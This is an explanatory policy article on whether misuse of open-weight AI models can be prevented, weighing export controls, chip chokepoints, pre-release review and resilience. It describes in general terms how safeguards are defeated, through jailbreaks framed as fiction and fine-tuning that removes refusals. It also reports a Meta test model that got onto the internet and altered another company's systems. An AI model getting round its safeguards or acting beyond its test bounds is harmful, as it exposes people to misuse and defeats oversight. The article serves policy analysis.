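# Can the Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models Be Prevented? Export Controls, Safeguards and Monitoring

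## What open weights are, and what prevention would have to achieve

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they start out largely random. The developer feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts every number slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights hold everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry, how to write a program and when to refuse a request. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers are combined, are enough to run the model.

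Many people loosely call such models open-source. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data, training code and method to themselves, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out, so users get the finished model but could not recreate it. This difference hardly matters for misuse, because someone who wants a model to write malware needs the weights but not the data.

### How a downloaded model runs

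The weights are a set of very large files on the user's machine. Free software loads them into memory, splits the user's text into tokens (fragments of words, each with its own number), and uses the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All of this happens on the computer that holds the files, which sends nothing to the developer and need not be online.

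Running a large model takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, brings that down to about 1.4 terabytes at four bits. That is still too much for practically any single consumer machine, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, runs on a Mac or PC with one graphics card, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights under a presidential order in 2024, notes that users can also run a model on computing power rented from a cloud service just as well as on their own.

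### Who publishes weights today

Chinese companies have led the field for most of 2026. In early November, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, in September, and Z.ai has GLM-5.3. Tencent has published a preview of its Hy4 and promised the final weights. Alibaba said in August that it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, but its newer Qwen4-Max Preview came out without an open-weight plan, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

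In the United States, Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Nvidia and the start-up Reflection also publish weights. Europe's main open-weight model is the French company Mistral's Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. In the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in September launched K2 Horizon, a set of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) lists training data and code among the published materials. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models.

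How these models compare with the best closed ones depends on the test. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon keeps out of training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. The held-out tasks are probably the better guide because no developer could have trained on them, though Amazon had a product to sell in both cases.

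### What a provider can do that a publisher cannot

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs). Claude and ChatGPT work this way. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider has controls that the publisher of a downloadable model lacks.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
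| Accounts | The provider can check who is asking and ban them | Anyone with the files can use them |
| Logs | The provider can search requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |
| Corrections | The provider can fix a fault for all users at once | Old copies stay as they were |
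| Shutdown | The provider can withdraw the model | The developer has no switch |

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests or removes dangerous knowledge from it, the weights themselves change, so the download includes these safeguards. Filters are separate programs that run on the provider's servers, so they are not part of the download.

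There are two ways to get around the safeguards that come with the weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it should refuse, such as a harmful request presented as fiction, without changing the weights. Tampering changes the weights or the internal computation so that the safeguards no longer work. It is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Fine-tuning has many legitimate uses, such as teaching a model a language it handles badly, and it costs far less than training from scratch. But it can also train a model to stop refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Whether developers can build safeguards that survive this kind of tampering is still a research question.

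NTIA notes that users also jailbreak hosted models, and that some have fine-tuned protections away through the provider's own API. A provider that notices can close the account and repair the model, but a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working for as long as somebody has that copy.

An open-weight model often runs on servers that belong to someone other than its developer. The Russian firm MWS Cloud now offers DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to business customers and processes their requests on its own infrastructure inside Russia, according to a company statement in CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). DeepSeek published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially. MWS Cloud could keep logs, run filters and ban customers if it chose to, or if Russian law required it. DeepSeek, the US government and the EU could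 do none of these things to MWS Cloud's customers.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A copy of a weight file works as well as the original, and deleting the original leaves every copy in place. Kimi's 5.6 terabytes take about half a day to download on a gigabit line and fit on one large hard disk. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but people who already have the files can still share them, including through BitTorrent. In this protocol, users fetch pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Mistral chose to release Mixtral 8x7B this way in 2023. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a figure from China's industry ministry of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Even if nearly all of these are repeat or automated downloads, nobody could trace the rest to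 recall them.

Meta learned this with LLaMA, its first widely known family of large language models. In February 2023 the company announced LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files as a torrent, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Meta could send takedown requests to websites, but it could not reach the copies on private machines. Meta had not chosen to make the weights public, but a release restricted to trusted people is only as secure as the least careful of them. A closed model carries the same risk if a thief can copy its weights.

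People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate agree that release can't practically be undone. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank focused on national security, calls it "effectively irreversible". So does dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the Drupal publishing software, who wants publication to be the default. CNAS adds that this matters because researchers may discover what a model can do, or find a technique that unlocks more, only after its release. NTIA notes that most research on the dangers of open models uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late to withhold it.

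Withdrawing a released model can still reduce the number of people who use it. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models tend to need commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests and similar legal steps more effective against them than against small models. A removed model also becomes harder to find, and many people will not go looking for a torrent. But withdrawal cannot bring the number of users to zero, and it is least effective against the people who most want the model.

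### Four aims that people run together

"Preventing misuse" can mean at least four things, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Stopping a state from releasing a model means changing a decision made by a few known people, such as officials in a ministry and the heads of some companies. Success is easy to check because any release of the weights would be public.

Stopping a state from abusing a model is a different problem, because a state with its own developers does not depend on published weights. If the Chinese government agreed that no Chinese company would publish weights again, its security agencies could still use every model those companies train, while foreigners and private users would lose access. A state without strong developers, however, may well rely on what others publish.

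Individuals who misuse models are numerous and mostly unknown, but each has limited money, skill and hardware. Small obstacles can therefore noticeably reduce how many succeed.

Stopping all misuse by anyone is by far the most demanding aim. It covers everyone from security services to lone hobbyists, and it fails if even one person misuses one copy. Once weights are public, achieving it would require controlling every computer that could run them, or at least monitoring what each one is doing.

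Success could mean that the harm never happens, or only that fewer people manage it or that it takes them more skill and money. Suppose a thousand people want to misuse a model and a restriction stops 99 per cent of them. The ten who remain are probably the most capable. If the harm is fraud, the restriction is a great success. If any one of the ten could start an epidemic, the restriction is still well worth having, but it has not prevented the danger.

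Delay is a third standard. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. Defenders can use that time to patch software, stock vaccines or write rules, but the delay achieves very little if they don't.

All three standards need a baseline, and the usual one is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. NTIA compares a release with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with weights that are already public. The last comparison matters because a new restriction can only affect models that haven't been published yet. NTIA also warns against using one unsafe model to justify releasing another.

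### Where control could act

Between the chip factory and the eventual harm there are five stages at which somebody could step in.

*Chips and training.* Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and few companies can make them. That makes chips a chokepoint, a stage that many actors must pass and few control. Governments measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations such as a multiplication. They restrict chips through export controls, laws that require a licence before specified goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or countries. The US also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled US items without a licence. Developers can weaken this chokepoint by substituting other chips. AI Central reports that Z.ai trained its earlier model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. Developers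 can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, to get some of its ability more cheaply.

Developers can also act by choosing what a model learns. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The published model scores only somewhat lower than an unrestricted version on one of Moonshot's own tests, solving 81 per cent of the problems compared with 90.5 per cent, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

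*Release.* In most places the developer alone decides whether to release a model's weights. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and, before releasing it, fine-tuned a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Meta keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Governments could require a licence at this stage. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before frontier models are exported, although Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, read the draft as providing automatic approval for open-source technology.

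*Distribution.* Hugging Face and the cloud companies' model catalogues can remove files, restrict who downloads them and check their origin. Licences can also set conditions on use. Kimi's requires a separate agreement from any company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year. Such terms bind identifiable businesses but do little to restrain anonymous users.

*Use.* A cloud company can find out who rents its machines. A firm that builds a product on a model decides which data and tools the model can reach, what the system logs and which actions need a person's approval. Governments can set rules for their own offices. Brand and Lambert describe a US order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. On a private computer, only the user can apply any of these controls.

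Most serious harms require something beyond a model's answer, such as a DNA order, a vulnerable computer network or a bank account for the proceeds. Companies and police can block the harmful act at these points without knowing which model, if any, was used. For example, a DNA supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer worked it out with a downloaded model or found it in a journal.

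## The case that total prevention is infeasible

Whichever of these stages a government chooses, some people will get past it. Several writers conclude that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from everyone and should put most of their effort into limiting the damage. Their argument has five premises:

1. Several developers can build capable models, and each decides independently whether to publish.
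2. One release is enough to make a capability available to everyone.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. Users can remove the safeguards.
5. Nobody can watch what people do on their own computers at an acceptable cost.

So some misuse will occur, whatever the law says.

Most of the premises are empirical, and some have better evidence than others. There is clearly more than one capable developer, though the number changes from year to year. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on hands-on biological knowledge that could help a weapon-maker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. However, only one laboratory may have a brand-new capability for the first weeks or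 months.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add, however, that only one person has to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can then download the altered version. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes large open-weight models.

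Even supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall the copies, so that premise is the safest. The premise about safeguards holds today, but it could fail if researchers find safeguards that last.

The premise about surveillance depends on how much a government would have to watch, which is a factual question, and on how much watching is acceptable, which is a matter of values. People who agree on the facts could therefore still disagree about the premise. Someone who expects an engineered pandemic may accept a great deal of surveillance.

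The premises also don't fully support the most frightening version of the conclusion. They show that people who want to misuse a model will be able to get one. For fraud or fake images, a model is nearly all they need. A biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so access to a model doesn't guarantee success.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous capability, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of withholding it in a given year. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so a release within the year is more likely than not even though each developer is fairly cautious. To raise the chance of no release to 90 per cent, each would have to withhold with a probability of about 0.99. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured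 the real ones.

Dangerous models could be released even if every developer meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), a philosophy paper, shows that agents who all want the common good but each act on their own judgement will take a shared risk more often than is optimal. For model releases, this means the developer who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody whether to take the risk.

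Actors can also obtain models by routes other than publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long an actor must wait for an adequate substitute when a developer withholds a model. The actor might develop one, steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. The paper assigns each route a constant rate and adds the rates together. By this method, the ten developers above have a combined rate of 1.05 releases a year, so the average wait for the first release is about eleven months, and any chance of theft shortens that wait.

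Commey states that his model assumes independence and rules out common shocks. That is a big assumption, because if one government licenses all ten laboratories and refuses permission with probability 0.9, the chance of no release in a year is 90 per cent instead of 35. The chance therefore depends on the number of separate decisions. The table gives the chance that nobody publishes when each decision-maker withholds with probability 0.9 a year.

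| Separate decision-makers | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 2 | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| 4 | 66% | 28% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% | under 1% |

In June 2026, the US government imposed something like a common decision on Anthropic and OpenAI. It banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). Officials lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. These were closed models, but the episode shows that one government can change the plans of two rival companies at once.

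It couldn't do the same to Chinese companies. Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models at almost exactly the same time, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed?* AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says that a Chinese model from that month may match Mythos on cybersecurity, and that its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. An American licence would therefore leave a large part of the supply unrestricted.

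If the United States, China, France and the UAE all licensed releases, four governments would make the decisions instead of ten or more laboratories, and the chance of no release in a year would be 66 per cent on these numbers. That improvement depends on all four wanting to refuse, and China's draft export rules may let open-source models through. Governments that see open models as a source of influence abroad may also refuse less often. If each refuses with probability 0.7, the chance that none permits a release falls to 24 per cent. Licensing also does not prevent leaks, which is how LLaMA's weights became public.

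The later columns of the table are less reliable than the first because they are calculated as if each year's decision were independent of earlier ones. A government that has refused for two years is probably more likely than average to refuse again. But the number of developers is unlikely to stay at ten.

### Why more developers keep catching up

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. The proposal would track advanced chips, lock down weights and build in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody will attempt one, but she thinks the proposed regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

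Toner's main reason is that access to a fixed level of capability is harder to control than access to the frontier. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few huge projects. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model capable enough for that task.

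She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and that even the cost of a leading model is insignificant to a state. Malicious actors can ignore licences. Governments could inspect the data centres where developers train models, but this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so restrictions would have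 to become increasingly draconian to keep working.

The two essays disagree about much else. Toner takes seriously the possibility of extremely fast progress and of humans losing control of AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and call catastrophic misalignment speculative. The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on either forecast, only on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of capability.

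### What its holders would do instead

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, which she counts from when experts can clearly forecast a capability, so it can begin before the dangerous model exists. If forecasters see a capability coming in January, the first closed model has it in July and an open-weight model has it the following April, defenders have fifteen months. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier, and restrictions on release delay its end. Toner supports both, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open ones catch up.

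For cybersecurity, she suggests using that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best available models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. She also thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create them.

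Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short, or several threats may arrive together. Somebody may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful about adapting to machines that humans can't control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. They would act before an attack to make damage less likely and less severe. Many of their proposals would be useful whatever happens with AI, including more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a free press strong enough to withstand disruption. They also support competition and open model releases, but more cautiously, because they accept that these could make a superintelligent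 system harder to control. They ask policymakers to be ready to change course.

They also object that restriction creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply all the powerful models, a flaw in one of them affects every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A policy that relies on secrecy also fails everywhere once the weights leak. Defences spread across society fail more locally, since a hospital that neglects its software mainly endangers its own patients. This advantage is smaller for a contagious disease, where one country's failure can endanger every other country.

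Resilience has its own feasibility problem, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, admits that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. Protecting every school, hospital and power grid takes thousands of competent decisions, whereas banning a release takes one order from the executive, so resilience may be infeasible too.

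Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine make a narrower case against blanket US export controls on open models in *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, which Just Security published in February 2025. They argue that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of open release, and that foreign actors could still get the models through theft or intermediaries. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States. Wilson and Hine propose instead that developers assess each model before release, with independent oversight. Low-risk models would stay public, and only vetted researchers would get a model that could, for example, help design biological weapons.

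Wilson and Hine's proposal is a better-aimed restriction. An American review would cover domestic misuse of American models, which export controls miss, but it would not bind Moonshot or Mistral. The proposal therefore still has the weakest-link problem, and it makes most sense as a way to avoid adding to the danger or to gain time.

### "Not total" does not mean "not worthwhile"

A critic can accept all five premises and still want restrictions, because a measure that stops most people and delays the rest may prevent a great deal of harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes this position. It accepts that even the strongest safeguards can't eliminate every threat, but says preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024), an early case for resilience, likewise presents adaptation as a complement to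 controls on development and diffusion.

In Commey's model, a restriction hinders opportunists more than sophisticated adversaries. His baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year without the release, so at that point the release adds, on average, only 39 per cent of the capability's value to them. An opportunist with no other route gains nearly all of it. These inputs are assumptions, but the ordering is plausible. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. If a government is mainly worried about a large number of unskilled people, controlling who can use it easily achieves most of what it wants.

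The same restriction also keeps the model from defenders. A small company that maintains software is less likely than a criminal group to steal weights or buy access on a grey market. Commey proves that, in his model, restriction gives adversaries more access over time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. He adds that this alone doesn't justify release, since opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh the difference in access.

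Toner largely agrees with the critic. She favours delaying wide access to gain time, and she reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, also want a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, but they put the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They worry that once the gap closes, a government that still wants to keep the capability out of reach would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

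This is a good argument against permanent denial, but a much weaker one against a temporary delay with a fixed end. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises another danger, that restriction uses up the money and political attention that resilience needs. That could happen, but with Mythos, restriction and resilience went together. While the model was private, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used it to find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead. Vaccines, stockpiles and pathogen surveillance take far longer, so a delay of a few months would help against a biological threat only if the work had begun well before the model appeared.

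## The case for control at a few chokepoints

Supporters of control at chokepoints accept that some people will get around any restriction, but think such control is still worth having. They want governments to find the stages where a few companies supply something that most misusers need and apply the rules there, rather than chase every copy of a model.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, makes this case for chips in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). It argues that smugglers can deliver chips only in small, irregular batches, at large markups and without warranties. Training a large model takes a steady supply of matching hardware for weeks at a time, which a black market is bad at providing. Lenders and business partners also back away when a deal might be illegal.

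This is plausible for training, but FDD goes too far in treating the black market as proof of success. Smuggling shows that buyers can't get all the chips they want legally, but not how many they end up with. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom, questions whether controls on China are as potent as their advocates claim. CoCom was the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War embargoes.

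### Where Khawam would apply export controls

Khawam (2026) applies the idea to models that anyone can download in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Developers lose control of these models once they publish the weights, but Khawam argues that US export controls can still reduce the risks at the right points. According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, these points include the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models.

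Controls at both points work without recalling files. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but anyone who wants to run or retrain the largest models still has to buy or rent hardware. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that US controls already cover some remote cloud services as well as shipped chips. A company that fine-tunes models for clients has a name, staff and a bank account, so a government can forbid it to serve particular customers. That could seriously hinder a foreign agency that has the weights but lacks the engineers. It would do much less against a skilled individual, or against anyone satisfied with a downloaded version whose safeguards have already been removed.

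Khawam sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves. The legal obstacle is that a US rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. A practical obstacle appeared with hosted models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If a company with user accounts and its own servers couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, the publisher of a downloadable file couldn't either.

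Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does. He wants officials to work out before the next crisis what their existing powers can achieve, which is a fairly modest goal for export controls.

### Chips, weights and uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes something more ambitious, a nonproliferation policy modelled on the one for weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their policy targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For great powers they rely on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. So even if the nonproliferation policy worked perfectly, it would not stop China's government from using its own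 models.

The policy has three parts:

- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced chips are. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories, add location features to chips and check that owners really had scrapped obsolete ones.
- *Information security* means keeping the weights of the most advanced models away from thieves and leakers.
- *AI security* means technical measures by AI companies to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

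Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. They think attackers also have it in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years because the system can't stop running or the supplier has gone out of business. A browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. Their argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for some capabilities than for others.

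Supporters of chokepoint controls compare chips with uranium, which gave governments something physical to control in the nuclear age. How well the comparison works depends on what is scarce, what inspectors can count and what people can copy.

| Item | Scarce? | Countable? | Copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, making it takes large and costly plants | Yes, by weight | No |
| Advanced chips | Yes, few companies can make them | Yes, if sellers and owners keep records | Only with an advanced chip factory |
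| Weights | Only until publication or theft | Inspectors can list the authorised holders but not the copies | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Dangerous capability | Only while few models have it | No, testers can only estimate it | Yes, by training or distilling another model |

The comparison with uranium works best for chips, but Toner's objection still applies: the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. Chips also have far more legitimate buyers than bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors have to find a few bad customers among many good ones.

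A bigger difficulty is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, can be compressed to about 1.4 terabytes. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each hold about 1.5 terabytes, so one or two servers are enough to run one copy. Inspectors can look for a building full of chips if someone is training a rival to Kimi, but to catch a criminal running Kimi they have to find a machine the size of a kitchen cupboard or a short rental from a cloud company.

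A better nuclear comparison for weights is a bomb design. Designs can leak, but a state that has one still needs uranium. Somebody who has a model's weights still needs chips, but eight chips are much easier to get than enough uranium for a bomb.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI research, argues that secretly automating the forbidden work would usually take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Denying either one would be enough to prevent it. Once such a model's weights are published, governments can no longer deny access to them, but they could still control the chips.

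The strength of that remaining barrier depends on the misuse. Automated research would probably occupy many chips for months, and a hacking campaign with thousands of simultaneous agents would also need a lot of hardware. But writing a convincing fraudulent email takes seconds on a small machine. Chip controls are therefore most useful against large-scale misuse and nearly useless against someone who needs only a few good answers.

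### The US review and its exemption for open models

Before a model is published, a government has to deal with only one developer, and there are no released copies to recall. The United States set up a limited review at this stage in 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). CBS News reported that officials finalised the framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

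Outsiders therefore know the review's scope only roughly. When Trump signed the order, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* expected the review to focus on models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. Three sources later told Axios that it covers closed frontier models whose capabilities could threaten national security and exempts open-source models, according to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. No public document specifies how capable a closed model must be before the review applies, or exactly which models count as open.

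The legal basis is thin. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. De Mooy writes that the process has depended on government pressure and on the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

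The June letter to Anthropic showed what that pressure could look like. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two provisions the department cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

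These provisions supported the order to Anthropic, but they don't create a general duty to submit models for review. Mondaq also calls it novel for the department to treat a model as a controlled item, or access to one as an export, so a company that refused to cooperate might have a reasonable case in court.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the exemption for open-weight models makes no sense. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't see why publishing a model's weights should let a developer escape a safety review. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet through a tester's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. At the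 time, Meta was planning to release the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, version 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could withdraw only 1.1 after release.

A review can still be useful when users can strip the safeguards afterwards, if the reviewers first strip them themselves and test what is left, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The review then measures what a determined misuser could get, which is the relevant measure because nobody can undo the release. MacCarthy defends review differently, replying that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak, because the provider of a closed model can at least close accounts and fix faults.

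MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He says bad actors would have to get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and US law can reach both. In fact, they could also share models over BitTorrent and run smaller ones at home, but a ban would still keep a dangerous model out of most businesses. He compares the ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison works better for fraud than for pandemics, because a single successful user could start a pandemic.

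Like MacCarthy, Anthropic supports testing open models. It has called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells closed models that compete with open ones, but the proposal would also apply to its own products.

### What if users just switch to Chinese models?

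Restraint by one country may only move users to another country's models. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China and would redirect the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models. Many users have already moved. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, around the time Anthropic had to switch off its two models. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

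Supporters of chokepoints reply that few developers are near the frontier at any time. When a dangerous capability is new, perhaps one or two companies have it, and a government may be able to reach all of them. Suppose again that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of publishing in a given year. The chance that none publishes within six months is 59 per cent with ten capable developers and 90 per cent with two.

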